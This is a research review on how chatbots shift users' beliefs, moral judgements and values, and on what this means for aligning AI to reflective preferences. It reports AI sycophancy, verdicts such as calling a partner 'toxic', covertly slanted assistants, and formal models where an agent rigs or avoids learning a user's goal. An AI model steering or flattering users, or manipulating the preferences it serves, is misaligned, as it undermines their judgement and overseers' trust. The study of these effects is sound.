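People ask chatbots for personal guidance much more often than they ask how to vote. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude could influence these users' views without raising the subject itself. Three-quarters of these conversations concerned health, careers, relationships or money, and smaller numbers concerned ethics, parenting or spirituality.

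Sharma and colleagues examined how conversations with AI chatbots might weaken people's judgement, using about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk. The system then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group for the researchers.

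The risk closest to this report's question is what the paper calls "value judgement distortion potential". It arises when someone lets the AI make moral judgements for them, for example by repeatedly asking whether they are a good person or who is right in an argument. Of the other two kinds of risk, one involves false beliefs and the other involves letting the AI make or carry out personal decisions. The table combines figures from the paper with rates from Anthropic's summary of it.

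| Kind of risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers use for illustration, a rate of one in 2,100 would mean about 48,000 a day. The risks were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

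In the moderate and severe cases involving value judgements, people usually asked Claude for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable. Claude sometimes called the partner "toxic" or told the person to leave, and people rarely pushed back. The company had not set out to promote a particular answer in these conversations, whereas the chatbot in the field experiment had to argue for one side during conversations about something else.

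#### Regret and approval

The people mentioned earlier who regretted sending AI-drafted messages came from a group of about 50 cases. They had usually written to a partner, former partner or relative, and several had damaged the relationship. Their action fails the test of reflective endorsement, but their values had not necessarily changed. Many seem to have regretted the messages because the words did not reflect what they cared about.

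People who had adopted false beliefs mostly did not express regret. In another group of about 50 cases, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, and some had ended relationships or lost money. Most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended. Someone who still holds such a belief might tell a researcher that they fully endorse it.

Ratings have a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that the person's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted. But the researchers often identified these cases by the person's expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be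 expected. They are therefore weak evidence that people approve at first and change their minds when they see the consequences.

Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude's behaviour changed, people became more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people started leaving ratings.

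#### What the records can't establish

The risk ratings describe how people used Claude, and a person who asks for a moral verdict may ignore it or agree with it because it matches what they already valued. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself. Their category shows where distortion could happen, which may be far from showing that anyone's values changed.

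Finding no cases of distorted value judgements is weak evidence that there were none. The researchers could detect one only if the person recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. Someone who gradually adopted the AI's standards over six months would probably never do that. Each record also covers only one conversation, so it can't show what the person thought the day before or did the day after.

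The automated ratings add further uncertainty. More than 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could often confuse mild and moderate cases and still meet that standard. In describing a programme that lets outside researchers study its data, Anthropic says results from this kind of tool depend on how researchers word their questions. Nobody can read the original conversations, so mistakes are hard to catch.

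As part of that programme, a Stanford group analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. This suggests that people usually stay in charge in work tasks, but people who wrote with a slanted assistant also felt in control while taking ideas from it.

Above all, these records have no control group. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner may already have decided to, and might have received the same advice from a friend. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned seeking help elsewhere. It says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes following up with people after they receive guidance. That could show whether they still stand by their decisions, but not what they would have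 decided without the AI.

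## Whether the shifts reach moral judgements and values

Since late 2022, researchers have run experiments on how chatbots affect people's moral views, using moral dilemmas, real quarrels and, in 2026, a standard questionnaire about values. People's moral judgements seem to shift at least as easily as their opinions on policy. It is much less clear that their values change too.

### Advice on sacrificing one person to save five

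In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They then showed each of 1,851 people in the US one of these answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the "bridge" version, they can stop the trolley only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path.

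The advice changed people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT rather than from a "moral advisor" made little difference.

In a second experiment with 1,269 people, the researchers removed the reasons from half of the answers, leaving only the recommendation. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) reports the results of both experiments for the bridge version.

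| Experiment and stated source | Reasons given? | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% |
| First, moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% |
| Second, ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| Second, ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Second, moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Second, moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Including reasons made no detectable difference to the advice's influence, although people found the advice more plausible with them. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any way out of it. In the conspiracy dialogues, by contrast, removing facts and arguments cut the effect by about two-thirds. But the trolley problem already contains its main argument, that five lives are more than one, so people may have learned little from ChatGPT's reasons.

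In the first experiment, 80% of people said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and they could all have been right. Suppose that, without advice, 44% would have approved of pushing the stranger. ChatGPT's advice could then have changed the judgement of as few as 19 people in 100, in one direction or the other, and the remaining 81 could truthfully say that it made no difference.

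People's views of what they would have said without advice are better evidence. Even these leaned towards whichever advice they had read, much as the assistant's slant affected people's memory of their earlier opinions in the social media writing experiment.

Both experiments excluded anyone who couldn't say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. In the first, this left 767 of 1,851 participants. Those who remembered the advice had probably paid more attention to it, so the results may overstate its effect on people in general.

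Early ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice, so its influence on different users partly cancelled out. A more consistent model could push everyone in the same direction. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the switch and bridge questions to two OpenAI models from 2024, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the stranger, but o1-mini did so in 40.1% of its replies and refused to answer in another third. The test used only one wording of each dilemma, so it is a poor guide to the advice current models give. It does show that a company can greatly change its chatbot's moral advice by releasing a new version, perhaps without meaning to.

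### Conversations about moral cases

The people in the trolley experiments only read an answer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong talked with a chatbot. They rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), before and after a five-minute conversation about each one. For four of the acts, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to change the rating by arguing for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, the conversation was instead about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

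When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people were in this comparison. Average ratings of the other acts hardly changed. Participants found the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the neutral one.

We can be less sure that the effect lasted. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues checked for this using acts that participants had rated above 5 but not discussed. These ratings didn't change immediately after the neutral chat, so the immediate effect of the persuasive chat looks real. Two weeks later, however, they had fallen too, so some of the apparent lasting persuasion may be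 drift.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* by Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two chatbots with opposite aims. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never using a person as a mere means, and the other from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without the chatbot.

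In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two approaches disagree about it. In the other half, the act isn't worth the harm, and both approaches reject it. Comparing the halves gives each person two scores:

- Consequences score = share of harms rejected when not worth it − share rejected when worth it
- Rules score = share of harms rejected when worth it ÷ (1 − consequences score)

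Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that outweigh their benefits and five of the ten that don't has a consequences score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Their rules score is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. The two scores help distinguish a person who cares less about rules from one who cares more about outcomes, though both would approve of more sacrifices.

Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD on the rules score and 0.98 SD on the consequences score, both in the direction of their chatbots. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD, about 59% and 74% of their original size. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' principles. But the follow-up reused the dilemmas people had discussed, so they may have just remembered their verdicts. New dilemmas would have been a better test of whether they had internalised the principles.

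A second experiment tested whether the change spread to political questions by asking 274 people to rate 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, gun restrictions and compulsory vaccination, after using a chatbot. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rules scores, and people with higher rules scores were less likely to say they would vote for any of the policies. The other chatbot raised consequences scores, but this had no clear effect on support for any policy.

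The result for the rule-based chatbot is weaker than it sounds because it is an indirect effect, which combines the chatbot's effect on the scores with the link between the scores and support for the policies. That link could have other causes, since the researchers didn't assign the scores at random. It is also odd that one moral outlook should go with less support for abortion rights, gun restrictions and the death penalty alike. Lyu and colleagues say this is because people who focus on rules don't want to be responsible for a change that might violate one. A simpler possibility is that people kept saying no after being encouraged to reject one proposed act after another. Wording some policies so that following the moral rule meant voting yes would help separate these explanations.

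### Values measured on a standard questionnaire

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measures values most directly. Participants read descriptions of people with various aims and rated how much each was "like me", from 1 to 6, in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. The main score compares personal values, such as achievement, power and independence, with social ones, such as tradition, security and care for others. To avoid repeating questions, the researchers split the questionnaire into three versions, which they had checked against each other beforehand.

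Each of the 200 US participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit and completed one version of the questionnaire after each. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

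After the conversations, people's priorities had shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 SD) more than in the group that only read. The shift was similar for all three models. It came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power, while ratings for caring for others hardly fell.

The difference between the groups had disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. This was partly because the reading group had also moved slightly towards personal values. Its score rose by 0.11 points, while the scores of those who had talked to a model fell by 0.20 to 0.27.

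Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting values, which usually change over years, from the values on their mind while they make a particular decision. A change that fades within one task is hardly a change in what someone cares about, but it still matters in practice, because someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer may accept it that afternoon.

The researchers suggest that the models may have passed on the individualism of the Western cultures that shaped them, but the experiment didn't test this. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time to think may have contributed.

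Changes in values can last longer when someone sets out to cause them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. An AI might be able to do the same, but no experiment seems to have tried this and measured values on an established scale weeks later. The dialogues on election fraud appealed to people's existing values and were not meant to change them.

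### Agreement that hardens a view

Chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

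The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming AI rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising (0.22 to 0.75). In an experiment with invented conflicts, the differences were 2.07 and 1.34 points. People trusted the affirming AI more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

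Cheng and colleagues compared the groups only after the conversation, and both groups had talked to an AI. The affirming AI may therefore have made people more sure of themselves, or the other AI may have made them less sure. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone later apologised. The affirming AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which suggests that people's values needn't have changed. Someone can care about a friendship as much as ever and still see no need to apologise, because the conversation didn't prompt them to think about how the friend felt.

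Flattery may also make opinions more extreme. *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues titled "Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence".

If a chatbot strengthened the views people already held, most studies of persuasion would miss it because they measure the average shift towards one side. Suppose 50 people rate a policy at 70 out of 100 and another 50 rate it at 30. A chatbot agrees with all of them, and each moves 10 points further from the middle. The ratings are now 80 and 20, but the average is still 50. To detect the change, researchers would have to measure each person's distance from the midpoint, which rose from 20 points to 30. They would also have to ask how confident people are, because someone can become more certain without changing their rating.

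Hardening is also a problem for the persistence test. Someone who still holds the same opinion a month later may seem to have a considered view, even if the chatbot only encouraged them. If they are now less willing to listen to the other side, their view is less considered than before, even though it looks more stable.

### Biases that people learn from AI

A chatbot can affect how people apply their values without discussing anything moral. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and chose "sad" 65% of the time.

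New participants then did the task with this AI, answering each time before they saw its answer. They showed almost no bias at first, but by the last set of trials they chose "sad" 61% of the time. Because they answered first, they couldn't have been copying the AI's answers and must have learned its bias. People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not become more biased.

In another task, participants estimated how many dots were moving to the right. A biased AI made their estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate. The effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate AI had influenced them more.

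A third experiment used pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion made of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before and 38% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figures were 28% and 27%.

These judgements are about facts rather than values. The question about managers, for example, is about who is likely to have the job, not who deserves it. But people need such judgements to act on their values. A recruiter who believes in equal treatment may still treat candidates unequally after learning to picture a manager as a White man, and a questionnaire about values would not detect this bias. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned biases last.

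### A changed value or a changed application?

The title of Teng and colleagues' paper refers to moral values, but participants rated particular acts. The chatbot's hidden instructions also suggest that it was mostly meant to change how people saw each case. When arguing for leniency, it was told to bring up factors such as pressure on the person, information they lacked, and whether the harm could be undone.

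A participant might rate the manager's promotion of his relative 8 for immorality, then lower her rating to 6 after the chatbot points out that the manager's family may have put him under great pressure. She may value fairness as much as before but think the manager had less choice, or she may now care less about fairness when family is involved. Two more questions could help distinguish these explanations.

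| What she rates | If only her view of the case changed | If she cares less about fairness to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, as first described | 6 | 6 |
| The manager, if nobody had put him under pressure | 8 | 6 |
| A judge who hears a friend's case without any excuse (rated 8 before) | 8 | Below 8 |

The eight acts in Teng and colleagues' experiment included a judge hearing a friend's case and a player who passes the ball only to close friends. Average ratings of undiscussed acts were stable, which suggests that participants didn't become more tolerant of wrongdoing in general. However, ratings later fell for undiscussed acts that people had first judged harshly, which could be a sign of growing leniency instead of drift. The experiment was too small to settle this by comparing the few acts that involve favouritism.

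Most of the evidence fits a change in how people apply their values at least as well as a change in the values themselves. Lyu and colleagues' scores come closer to measuring a general moral outlook because they combine many dilemmas, but people had discussed all of them with the chatbot. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, suggests giving people repeated advice on different dilemmas to see whether they eventually adopt the adviser's moral outlook. If they do, their answers to dilemmas the adviser never mentioned should change too.

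#### How the moral shifts do on the six tests

| Test | Moral judgements | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Partly passed after two weeks, on cases people had already discussed | Failed by the next task |
| Disclosure | Hardly tested | Not tested |
| Opposing arguments | Not tested | Not tested |
| Spread | Mixed | Not tested |
| Behaviour | Only intentions | Not tested |
| Endorsement | Not tested | Not tested |

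The mixed result for spread comes partly from a second question in Teng and colleagues' experiment, about how much punishment an act deserved. Someone who decides that an act is less immoral should usually think it deserves less punishment, but participants' punishment ratings followed the chatbot only weakly and inconsistently. This could mean that the new moral judgements were shallow, although people can also have separate reasons for punishing an act, such as deterring others.

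Many of Krügel and colleagues' participants knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, but not that it had given others the opposite advice. The researchers could easily have tested disclosure and opposing arguments together by showing participants both answers and asking them to judge again. Anyone who had adopted ChatGPT's verdict just to avoid a hard choice would then have had to make the choice themselves.

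Researchers don't seem to have run any experiment in which they told people that an AI had shifted their values and later asked whether they endorsed the change. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people who talked to an AI limited to the world of 1930 reported more "reflective insight" than those who talked to a modern one. But someone can find a conversation insightful without approving of how it changed them.

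Usage records can't fill this gap, because Sharma and colleagues counted a value taken from Claude as a distortion only if the person later disowned it. That rule leaves out anyone who examined such a value and had good reasons to keep it.

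## What the findings show about an assistant that takes part in reflection

Some researchers want AI to act on what people would want after reflection, because people's present wishes can rest on mistakes. But if an AI assistant also helps people reflect, it may change the wishes it is supposed to act on. The experiments with slanted assistants help show how serious this problem is, although those experiments had other purposes.

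### Aiming at what people would want

The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should similarly predict what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those predicted wishes agree.

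Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once. Other predictions would take years of education to explain to him, and he might never understand some of them. Yudkowsky would trust the AI less as predictions become harder to explain to Fred or less certain. He would also require much stronger evidence for the AI to act on people's behalf than for it to hold back from something they would regret.

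In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the philosophical view behind such proposals, that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. The view explains how people can be wrong about what matters to them, but it is hard to say which changes make a person more ideal. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether their ideal self would have read it. After reading it they would say yes, but they would be judging as an egoist.

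The order of experiences may matter too, because someone who reads one book before another could end up with different values from someone who reads them in the opposite order. Letting the ideal self decide which process was best doesn't help. Carlsmith points out that a brainwashed person could also describe the brainwashing as seeing the light, and concludes that a self's approval of its own values is too easy to get. He thinks people partly have to choose their values, and can treat their possible ideal selves as advisers.

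### The argument, premise by premise

These worries don't depend on AI, but the experiments make one version of them more concrete:

1. AI should aim at the views and values a person holds when their reflection ends.
2. An assistant takes part in that reflection.
3. Assistants with opposed slants lead similar people to different views.
4. Some of that difference lasts until reflection ends.
5. So what the AI should aim at depends partly on the assistant.

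Premise 1 is a choice about what AI is for, and some researchers reject it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) disputes the idea that humanity has a hidden shared goal for AI to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also aims at human flourishing but doesn't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. The argument applies differently to people who hold these positions, but they still have to decide which influences on people are acceptable.

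Premise 2 is clearly true of some everyday use, since people already ask chatbots what to do in their own lives. It is less obviously true of Yudkowsky's proposal, in which the AI predicts people's reflection instead of taking part in it. But the AI would have to start from real people, who may have used assistants for years. Yudkowsky also describes a loop he had not yet resolved, in which the AI predicts what people will value and then helps shape that future by acting on its prediction.

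The experiments support premise 3 well for beliefs and opinions. AIs with opposite slants moved similar people in opposite directions, both in dialogues about conspiracy theories and in writing about social media. In exploratory analyses, Costello and colleagues found that belief in theories the AI hadn't discussed also rose or fell depending on which side the AI took. The evidence on values is much more limited. Chatbots that reasoned from opposed moral principles made people's judgements of dilemmas diverge, but the one experiment that used a standard values questionnaire didn't compare opposite slants, and its effect disappeared by the next task.

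Premise 4 has the least support, because two people can disagree halfway through their thinking and still reach the same view. A more exact account of what it means for an AI to influence the goal it is learning would help show how the experiments bear on this premise.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied AI agents that learn their goal while acting on what they have learned so far. A reward function, R, is a rule that scores outcomes, so learning R means learning the goal. A history, h, is everything the agent does and observes. The learning process, ρ, gives the probability of each goal after a complete history, P(R | h, ρ). The agent's policy, π, is how it chooses actions.

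Learning is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. Let μ be one way the world might be, ξ the agent's initial probabilities for the different possibilities, and η a fixed rule for how likely each goal is in each possible world. The process is uninfluenceable if some η satisfies this equation for every goal and every complete history:

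P(R | h, ρ) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The history then matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in.

Learning is unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, which goal it will learn. Let e(h) be the average of the possible goals after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point h′ that the agent has reached, this sum is the same for every policy π:

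Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | h′, π, ξ) × e(h)

If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are still influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent they ask tells them.

| What the parents would say | What choosing a parent does | Kind of learning |
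|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Reveals an answer that was already settled | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | Can change the answer, but not the 50% chance of each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

Suppose banking scores 10 for a child who aims to be a banker, while medicine scores 1 for a child who aims to be a doctor. In the riggable case, an agent that maximizes its score will ask the mother, even if asking her lowers the score by a point under either goal, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

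An agent can also gain by not asking. In one simulation, both parents would have answered "doctor", and the agent learned to ask neither so that it could keep giving banking half the weight. An assistant with the same incentive might avoid asking a question if the user's answer would make its job harder.

#### What two opposed groups can show

Under Armstrong and colleagues' test, a learning process is riggable if two policies have different expected results. Experiments with opposed slants make a similar comparison, because the assistant's policy is the only systematic difference between the groups. The conspiracy dialogues moved the groups' ratings apart, so if an AI took its goal from people's ratings straight after a conversation, its learning process would be riggable.

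This is an analogy, because a rating of a conspiracy theory isn't a goal. The analogy is strongest where an AI would act on the user's opinion, for example by drafting a letter to a politician on their behalf.

Comparing one slanted assistant with a control group could also reveal riggability, but a shift might instead occur because any serious conversation brings people closer to the view they would eventually reach. That explanation is unlikely when assistants with opposed slants move people in opposite directions, since people with similar starting positions and the same endpoint should move in the same direction.

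Equal averages would not prove that an assistant had no influence. Half of each group might end up supporting a proposal, but those supporters might not have supported it if they had used the other assistant.

#### Why the end of a session is too early

The definitions concern complete histories, but most experiments measure views after one conversation, and later conversations can change the result considerably. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the two groups were about 26 points apart after one conversation. The difference fell to about 6 points after a second conversation corrected the false claims made to participants who had heard the case for their theory.

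Further reflection might or might not remove the rest. The effect of the policy dialogues had mostly disappeared after ten months, which is mild evidence that people's views converge again, though forgetting may explain this just as well as reflection does.

### Serving preferences that the AI can change

Armstrong and colleagues treat the goal as something the AI learns. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the person's preferences themselves as changing. It defines the AI's influence by comparing how those preferences develop with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing.

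In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He rates being shown them at −100 at first and +100 once he has changed. His ratings add up to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that maximizes this total over three or more steps does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start.

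One could respond that the AI should count different ratings. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets, including the five below.

| What the AI should satisfy | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The AI may gain by making the person easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Their earlier objections to being changed don't count |
| Their preferences at the start | The AI may lock in views they would have good reason to give up |
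| One privileged set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| Only what all their possible preferences rate at least as highly as doing nothing | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |

Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's proposal in the fourth row. None of the eight targets avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution. They also think that a common way of training chatbots resembles the second row, because people judge a reply after reading it, which can reward flattery.

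Bob's ratings could follow the same pattern if he hated exercise until an AI coaxed him into a month of running, a change that most people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not settle which influence is legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* therefore sets conditions on how preferences develop, including that people have good information and protection from manipulation. Another condition is reflective endorsement, but it has the problem in the second row if people judge by their final preferences.

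### How the effects of repeated sessions could add up

Someone may use an assistant to think about the same question many times. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person has one session a month with an assistant that always favours the same side, each session moves their view by 5 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains at the next session. The 40% figure is close to what researchers found a month after the policy dialogues.

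After the first session the shift is 5 points. By the second session 2 of those points remain, and that session adds another 5, for a total of 7. The total is 7.8 after the third session and 8.1 after the fourth. With more sessions, the shift just after each one approaches 5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 8.3 points, and the shift just before each one approaches about 3.3. Two similar people whose assistants push them in opposite directions would end up about 16.7 points apart just after their sessions.

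The result depends heavily on both numbers.

| Shift from each session | 10% survives | 40% survives | 80% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.1 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 5 points | 5.6 | 8.3 | 25 |
| 10 points | 11.1 | 16.7 | 50 |

With 40% survival, the shift nearly reaches its limit after three sessions, while with 80% survival it takes about ten sessions to get 90% of the way. With 100% survival, the formula would let the shift grow without limit, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the model must fail somewhere.

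The least realistic assumption is probably that every session has the same effect, since an assistant may run out of new arguments. If each session had half the effect of the one before, the shift would be 5 points after the first session, 4.5 after the second and about 3 after the third, so more sessions would not produce a larger shift. Costello and colleagues also found that frequent AI users changed their views less than other people did, though they may have differed in other ways.

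There is little direct evidence that effects on people's views accumulate. Velez and colleagues saw no clear build-up over eight weeks of covert arguments, but many of their participants encountered the topic rarely or never, so the study is a weak test of what monthly conversations would do.

In the model, the considered view the AI attributes to a person depends a lot on when it asks. It would record a shift of 8.3 points straight after a session, but about half a point three months after the sessions stopped. To find out what someone thinks on reflection, an AI should therefore wait a while after helping them think before it asks.

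### Objections and replies

#### People are supposed to respond to evidence

If an assistant shows someone good evidence and they change their mind, their reflection has worked. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' definition, under which learning facts about the world doesn't make a process influenceable. A person who drops a conspiracy theory after learning how a building collapsed may just have reached the endpoint of their reflection sooner.

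But this can't explain why people move in both directions. When opposed assistants push similar people towards opposite answers to a factual question, at least one group has usually moved away from the truth. Accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem either. Costello and colleagues told an AI to use only accurate arguments for conspiracy theories, and belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of those conversations where the claims were most accurate. The view a person ends up with would be safer if both assistants eventually had to present all the important evidence, because it would then depend less on who had selected the evidence.

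#### Nobody reflects without being influenced

Friends, books and teachers affect what people come to value. Carlsmith imagines falling in love with someone who loves the Stoics, moving to Delaware with her, and ending up with different ideas as a result. Yudkowsky accepts that even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could affect humanity's future. He isn't troubled by the possibility of several endpoints, as long as they are good.

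So a conclusion isn't open to objection just because the person reached it partly through an assistant. But an assistant's influence differs from ordinary influence in two ways. Friends influence people in many directions, whereas a widely used assistant could push millions of people in the same direction. And if an AI's success depends on satisfying the preferences it helps to form, then unlike the bird, it has an incentive to steer them.

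Carlsmith also suggests that a person's possible ideal selves may agree on some things, such as not torturing cats, even if they disagree about a lot. An AI could act more confidently on these points of agreement than on conclusions that depend on which assistant the person used. For the other conclusions, it would help to follow Yudkowsky's rule of requiring less evidence to hold back than to act.

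#### In ordinary use, the effects are small

In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, eight weeks of covert argument had only about a tenth of the effect of one overt conversation. Most political topics also came up rarely on their platform. Abortion accounted for 0.04% of conversations and immigration for 0.3%. These findings are a strong objection to the claim that assistants are already changing people's political views without their noticing.

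This objection is weaker when someone asks an assistant to help them think, because they raise the topic themselves. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the same platform. A person deciding whether to leave a secure job may discuss it with an assistant for an hour and come back the next week. The field experiment can't show how far such conversations change people's views, or how often an assistant would be slanted on a question like this.

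#### People can look for the other side

Often they can, and on public controversies other people will probably bring it to them.

However, people need some reason to look for opposing arguments, and most who wrote with slanted assistants didn't notice the slant. Opposing arguments may also be hard to find on private questions, because nobody campaigns for staying in a particular marriage the way opponents campaign against a tax. A person who asks an assistant about leaving may have to think of the reasons to stay without help.

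### Comparing remedies

The best-tested remedy is to require the AI to be accurate. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, this made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, without clearly weakening its arguments against them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would make accuracy and honesty minimum requirements that even people's idealised wishes could not override. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal might deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve, but these requirements would forbid it. That seems sensible, since an assistant could otherwise steer people towards accepting its deception. But the requirements give less protection on questions of value, because fact-checking can't settle whether a career matters more than living near one's parents.

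An assistant can be accurate and still cherry-pick, a problem that balanced argument addresses. In Velez and colleagues' social media experiment, the one-sided chatbot produced a difference in views that balance would have avoided, and part of that difference remained three weeks later. The balanced chatbot may still have influenced people, because someone has to decide which considerations count and how much space each gets. In the values experiment, even chatbots instructed not to recommend anything shifted people's priorities for a short time.

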